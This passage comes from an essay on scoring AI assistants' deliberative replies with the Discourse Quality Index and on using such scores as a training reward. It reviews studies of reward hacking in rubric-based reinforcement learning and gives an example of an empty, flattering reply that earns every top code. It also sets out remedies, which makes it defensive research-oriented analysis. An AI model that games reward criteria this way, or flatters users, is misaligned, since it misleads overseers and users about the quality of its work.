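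Comparing the user with a reference group would prevent the assistant from raising the score just by agreeing with her. The DRI can be split into individual scores, each based on the pairs that include that person. A developer could take the answers of people who had already deliberated about rent control, add the user's answers before and after her conversation, and see whether her reasons and preferences became more consistent with theirs. But the assistant could still raise the score by steering her toward the group's way of connecting reasons to policies, even if she had noticed something that the group had missed. The developer would also need a survey and a human forum for every topic, which is impractical for an assistant that discusses thousands of them.

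Another approach is to measure how well one person's reasons fit together. Hino's *Measuring the Quality of Deliberation Within* proposes a Reasoning Quality Index that would separate "deliberation within", a person's own reflection, from "deliberation with" other people. Deliberation within is closer to what an assistant can offer a single user. Suppose a user says her main concern is keeping rents low for current tenants, but the policy she ranks first does the least for them. The assistant could point this out and ask whether another consideration explains her ranking. A good measure would have to allow for that possibility. It would also not show whether she understood anyone who disagreed with her, and that understanding is the point of meta-consensus.

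The DRI is better suited to evaluating an assistant's effect on groups. Researchers could repeat Google DeepMind's experiment with online chats, adding a DRI survey before the chatbot conversation and another after the group discussion. Participants would have to rank several policies, since a rating of one policy can't produce a rank correlation. A group of three has only three pairs of people, so each group's score would be noisy, but averages over a few hundred groups could show whether the chatbot improved people's reasoning as well as their talk.

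## Using the measures as a training reward

The argument for training an assistant on a discourse quality score has four premises:

1. The codes track good discourse.
2. A language-model judge can assign them accurately enough.
3. Training that raises an assistant's codes makes its replies better.
4. The improvement carries over to situations that the training did not cover.

The codes do not measure truth, and judges assign some of them poorly, so the evidence on both is mixed. Even if both were sound, Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that training on them would improve replies.

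Such a reward is attractive mainly because a developer can see what earns it. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by adding gender bias to the preference data for a job recommendation task. When they used standard reward models, the trained assistant recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the bias grew. When they used a reward made of separately scored criteria, the assistant's recommendations changed little, because none of the criteria measured which gender a recommendation favored.

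No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a DQI score. Shizgal and colleagues suggest using automated discourse scores to spot unusual behavior in debates, evaluate legislators and alert facilitators to dissatisfied participants, but they don't mention training. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists of some arithmetic, the coding rules, and experiments that rewarded something similar.

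### Choosing the best of 16 replies

The mildest way to optimize for a score is to write several replies and keep the highest-scoring one, as the Habermas Machine does with its 16 candidate statements. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

The gain in human-judged quality depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and people's. Suppose the two have a joint normal distribution, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. The expected human score H of a reply with a judge's score of j is then

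E[H | J = j] = ρj

so choosing the best of 16 raises the human score by 1.77ρ. In the group chats of *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, ρ was 0.70 for the total DQI score and 0.05 for respect toward groups. The table gives the expected gains in standard deviations.

| Replies to choose from | Judge's score | Human score, total DQI | Human score, respect toward groups |
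|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.16 |

Selecting on the total would produce a large gain, but selecting on respect toward groups would produce almost none. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would see the same improvement in both cases. Even with a correlation of 0.25, near the top of the plausible range for respect, selecting from 16 replies would produce a gain of only 0.44.

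These figures are probably too optimistic for an assistant. Sixteen replies by one model to one prompt differ much less in quality than the chat messages did, so the judge's errors account for more of the differences in score, and the correlation with human scores falls. The human raters also used the same DQI rubric as the judge, so a reply that gains 1.24 standard deviations would get higher DQI codes from people but might not be more useful.

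### Why training can do worse than selection

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The judge's scores contain bias, such as a systematic preference for long or flattering answers, and noise, which is random error. Choosing the best of 16 replies selects for some of each. In training, random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, while bias pushes the model in the same direction every time. If the judge adds a point for compliments on every prompt, the model will learn to give them.

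Training also produces new kinds of replies, and the correlation of 0.70 may not hold for them. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that optimizing a learned reward model past a certain point lowered the score from a more trustworthy "gold" reward model.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. A judge rewarded each answer for meeting a list of criteria specific to that question. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models from different companies checked the answers against the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues then calculated how many of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three models.

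With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. In about a third of all rejected cases, the judge had credited something the answer didn't state. If a DQI judge made the same mistake with implicit reasons, the assistant might learn to hint at reasons instead of giving them.

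The stronger judge did not solve the problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared them without the criteria. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete than the original's (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

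Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the criteria are the cause. About 90% of the reward was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Their evidence is correlational, and they trained only once in each setting. The DQI has the same imbalance, because an answer earns top codes for what it contains and loses nothing for padding, vagueness or error.

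### A reply that earns every top code

Suppose again that a user wants the city to make its buses free, and her brother wants to keep the fares because he worries about revenue. An assistant could reply:

> The city should make its buses free. Passengers would keep their fare money, which would leave them more to spend, and nobody would need a ticket, which would save time. This would benefit society as a whole and help the poorest most. Bus passengers are the heart of our city. Your brother's proposal is thoughtful, and his point about revenue is important. A balanced scheme, with free travel at some times and fares at others, could work for everyone.

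| DQI category | What earns the code | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | Two linked reasons: more money to spend and less time spent on tickets | 3 |
| Content of justification | "Society as a whole" and "the poorest" | 2a and 2b |
| Respect toward groups | Passengers are "the heart of our city" | 2 |
| Respect toward demands | The brother's proposal is "thoughtful" | 2 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | His point about revenue is "important" | 3 |
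| Constructive politics | Free travel at some times and fares at others | 2 |

The reply also gets the top score for participation, because nobody interrupts the assistant. Its five-category sum is 12 out of 12, compared with 6 for reply A and 10 for reply B.

The user learns almost nothing from it, though. It leaves out how the city would replace the lost revenue, how many people would switch to the bus, and when travel would be free. If we replaced buses with museums and passengers with visitors, nearly every sentence would still make sense. A coder who noticed this would still have to assign the same codes.

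For comparison, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* quotes a high-scoring message about live facial recognition. The participant conceded that the technology had advantages, objected that scanning everyone in public went too far, and proposed that police instead search recordings after a crime, with a warrant. This message also contains a concession, a reason and an alternative, but they are specific enough for someone to dispute or act on.

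A detailed, useful reply can earn the same 12 points on the DQI as the empty bus reply, so training on the DQI would not necessarily produce empty replies. But the reward would not favor useful replies either, and empty ones are easier to produce because they require no knowledge of the topic.

### Better arguments and better judgment

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports the closest test of whether rewarding good arguments improves a model. The researchers hoped that a model trained to argue well about moral questions would also judge them better.

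The training material was 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic solver checked that each dilemma involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together, which ruled out easy compromises. A small model, the 4B version of Gemma 4, wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders on 15 aspects of argument quality, and arguments that won more comparisons received more reward. A penalty discouraged long answers.

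The judge had done fairly well on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. It left a third of the pairs undecided, mostly because its choice changed when the two arguments were swapped. On the rest, it agreed with human preferences 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% when those preferences were strongest. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the trained model on moral questions not used in training.

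| Test result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had learned to sound decisive. It used "must" and "should" far more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Its verdicts became more stable, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided story and slightly worse at understanding fables.

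Training on a DQI reward would probably produce a different style, since an assistant that stopped linking its reasons to its demands would lose points for justification. But the experiment still gives reason to doubt that higher scores mean better replies. The judge's preferences mostly matched people's on human-written arguments, yet training on those preferences changed how the model wrote without improving how it judged. Testing a DQI judge on speeches by MPs or messages from chat participants is therefore not enough to show that it would make a good reward.

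The result comes from one small model trained on its own ratings of its outputs, and training with a larger, separate judge model might have improved it more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version of the training only once. However, two variants, one of which used invented dilemmas, also made verdicts more stable without reducing sycophancy.

Putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt, without any training, made its verdicts even more stable. They changed only 2.1% of the time, and the model sided with the storyteller in only 26.8% of cases. But prompting had side effects too, as the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

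### Whether the gains carry over

The evidence that training carries over to new situations is more encouraging. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained Qwen3-14B to treat the American left and right alike, using only about 1,000 prompts. For half the prompts, the reward depended on whether the answer's framing fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. For the other half, it depended on how directly and thoughtfully the model helped.

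Phan and colleagues then tested the model on paired topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% for consistent framing and from 51.6% to 95.1% for helpfulness. The best of the frontier models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had supplied the training rewards, but GPT-5.5 scored this test, so the gains were not limited to the judge used in training.

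The model's score also rose on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses quite different prompts, from 82% to 98%. This is good evidence that training can teach a general habit of treating two sides alike, at least in single answers about American politics. As Phan and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the habit persists through a long conversation in which the user gradually reveals her opinions. The framing reward also depends on the two model-written examples. If one is more extreme than the other, the midpoint moves toward it.

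Gaebler and colleagues found similar carry-over when they changed the weights of individual criteria. They had translated Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored behaviors and used 89 of them in these experiments. When they increased the reward for conservative arguments and reduced it for liberal ones, three open models became more conservative, even on topics left out of training. But increasing the reward for helpfulness also made the models more helpful with harmful requests.

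A developer could probably adjust an assistant's tendency to give reasons or offer compromises in the same way. But Gaebler and colleagues used a procedure close to the selection arithmetic above. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it. They say that stronger optimization, in which the model learns from its own new answers, might still lead to reward hacking.

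The choice of training material matters too. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training directly on cases like those in a test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. Training a model instead to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. If discourse training works similarly, training an assistant on DQI-scored debates may mostly improve its performance in such debates, while teaching it why people owe their opponents a fair hearing might have a broader effect.

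Carry-over is useful only if the model has learned what the training was meant to teach. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, the decisive style also carried over to new tests, but judgment did not improve.

### Multiplying scores and adding gates

A developer can discourage some shortcuts by choosing how the reward combines scores. Phan and colleagues note that a model can appear fair by hedging on every political question, which is balanced but unhelpful, or by adopting the slant of every prompt, which helps the user but isn't balanced. On the prompts about framing, they therefore multiply the balance score by a helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced refusal scores zero.

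A DQI reward could multiply the total by an accuracy score in the same way. This would penalize false reasons but not the formulaic reply about buses, which contains hardly anything that could be false. A helpfulness score could penalize that reply, but only if the judge can tell that it is empty.

A gate is stricter because an answer has to pass one test before its score on another counts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a reward that adds a bonus for quality only if an automatic check confirms that the answer followed instructions. Models trained this way generally got higher quality scores, but these scores came from the same scoring prompt as the bonus, so they are weak evidence of better answers. The paper's own method, which needs no judge, did better on 10 of 11 measures with one model and on 7 of 11 with another. A gate for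 assistants could require one complete and accurate reason before respect or compromise earned any points. But if every reply to a hard question failed the gate, the model would have nothing to learn from.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, go further by tying the reward for discussion to its result. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to compare two answers by writing out a discussion among several imaginary evaluators and then giving a verdict. The reward is higher when evaluators change their minds in response to each other's arguments, provided the change leads to the correct verdict. It is lower when the discussion turns a correct majority into a wrong verdict.

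The trained judge was right 74.5% of the time on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 67.1% for the best of the other models in the paper. These figures are for the whole method, which includes two other rewards and an imitation stage, so they don't show how much the discussion reward contributed. The discussion reward does remove the incentive for evaluators to change their minds just for show.

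But the method requires someone to know the correct verdict in advance, and nobody has one for whether a city should make its buses free. A developer could use the method for factual parts of the dispute, such as what happened to passenger numbers in cities that abolished fares, but would still need a judge for the rest.

### More judges and better rules

Using several judges is a sensible precaution, although the judges may share some errors. A developer should at least train with one company's model and evaluate with another's, as Phan and colleagues did.

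Another inexpensive remedy is to leave a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to exploit a fixed list. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and reports that leaving out 30–50% of the criteria works best. But the formulaic reply has the top code in every category, so it would get full marks whichever categories the developer left out.

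The rules therefore need to be fixed, preferably before training begins, as in *RubricArmor*. A developer could write empty replies, see which ones score well, and revise the rules until none do. For example, a mediating proposal might score a 2 only if it specifies who would do what.

In their checklist, Gaebler and colleagues ask that each criterion cover a single behavior and that a higher score always mean more of that behavior. The DQI's content category, which mixes group interests with the common good, meets neither requirement.

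A penalty for sycophancy should apply when a model defers to the user on substance, not when it is warm or respectful. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote people's responses to sound more receptive to the other person's view. Tests for social sycophancy then classified the responses as more sycophantic, even though their conclusions had not changed. Isley and colleagues also found a simple way to make models much more receptive without making them defer more to users on substance.

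### Checks by people and effects on users

People should also code a sample of replies throughout training, and the developer should never use these codes in the reward. If the judge's score keeps rising while the human codes level off, training should stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with the weak judge, its score was highest at or near the end of training, but the three frontier models' scores had peaked partway through, so the reward never showed that training had gone on too long.

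Bosley estimates that expert coding costs about $10 per speech, so coding 200 replies at each of ten points in training would cost about $20,000. But experts who follow the DQI would also give top codes to the formulaic reply. The developer should therefore ask other people, without showing them the codebook, which of two replies they would rather have if they had to make the decision. They should not be the users who have just talked to the assistant, since users tend to rate flattering assistants highly.

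The most direct remedy would be to reward an assistant for how well its users argue afterwards. The formulaic reply would probably do badly on this measure, because it gives the user nothing to say when someone asks where the money will come from. But the feedback would be slow and expensive to collect. In the Google DeepMind experiment, three people spent about half an hour each to produce one group score, and reinforcement learning would need many thousands of scores. An assistant could also learn to give users impressive phrases to repeat. For now, effects on users are more practical as a final test than as a training reward.

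The chatbot in that experiment also improved discussions through its instructions, without training on the DQI. A developer should try instructions first, because they are much easier to correct than a trained habit if the scores turn out to be misleading.
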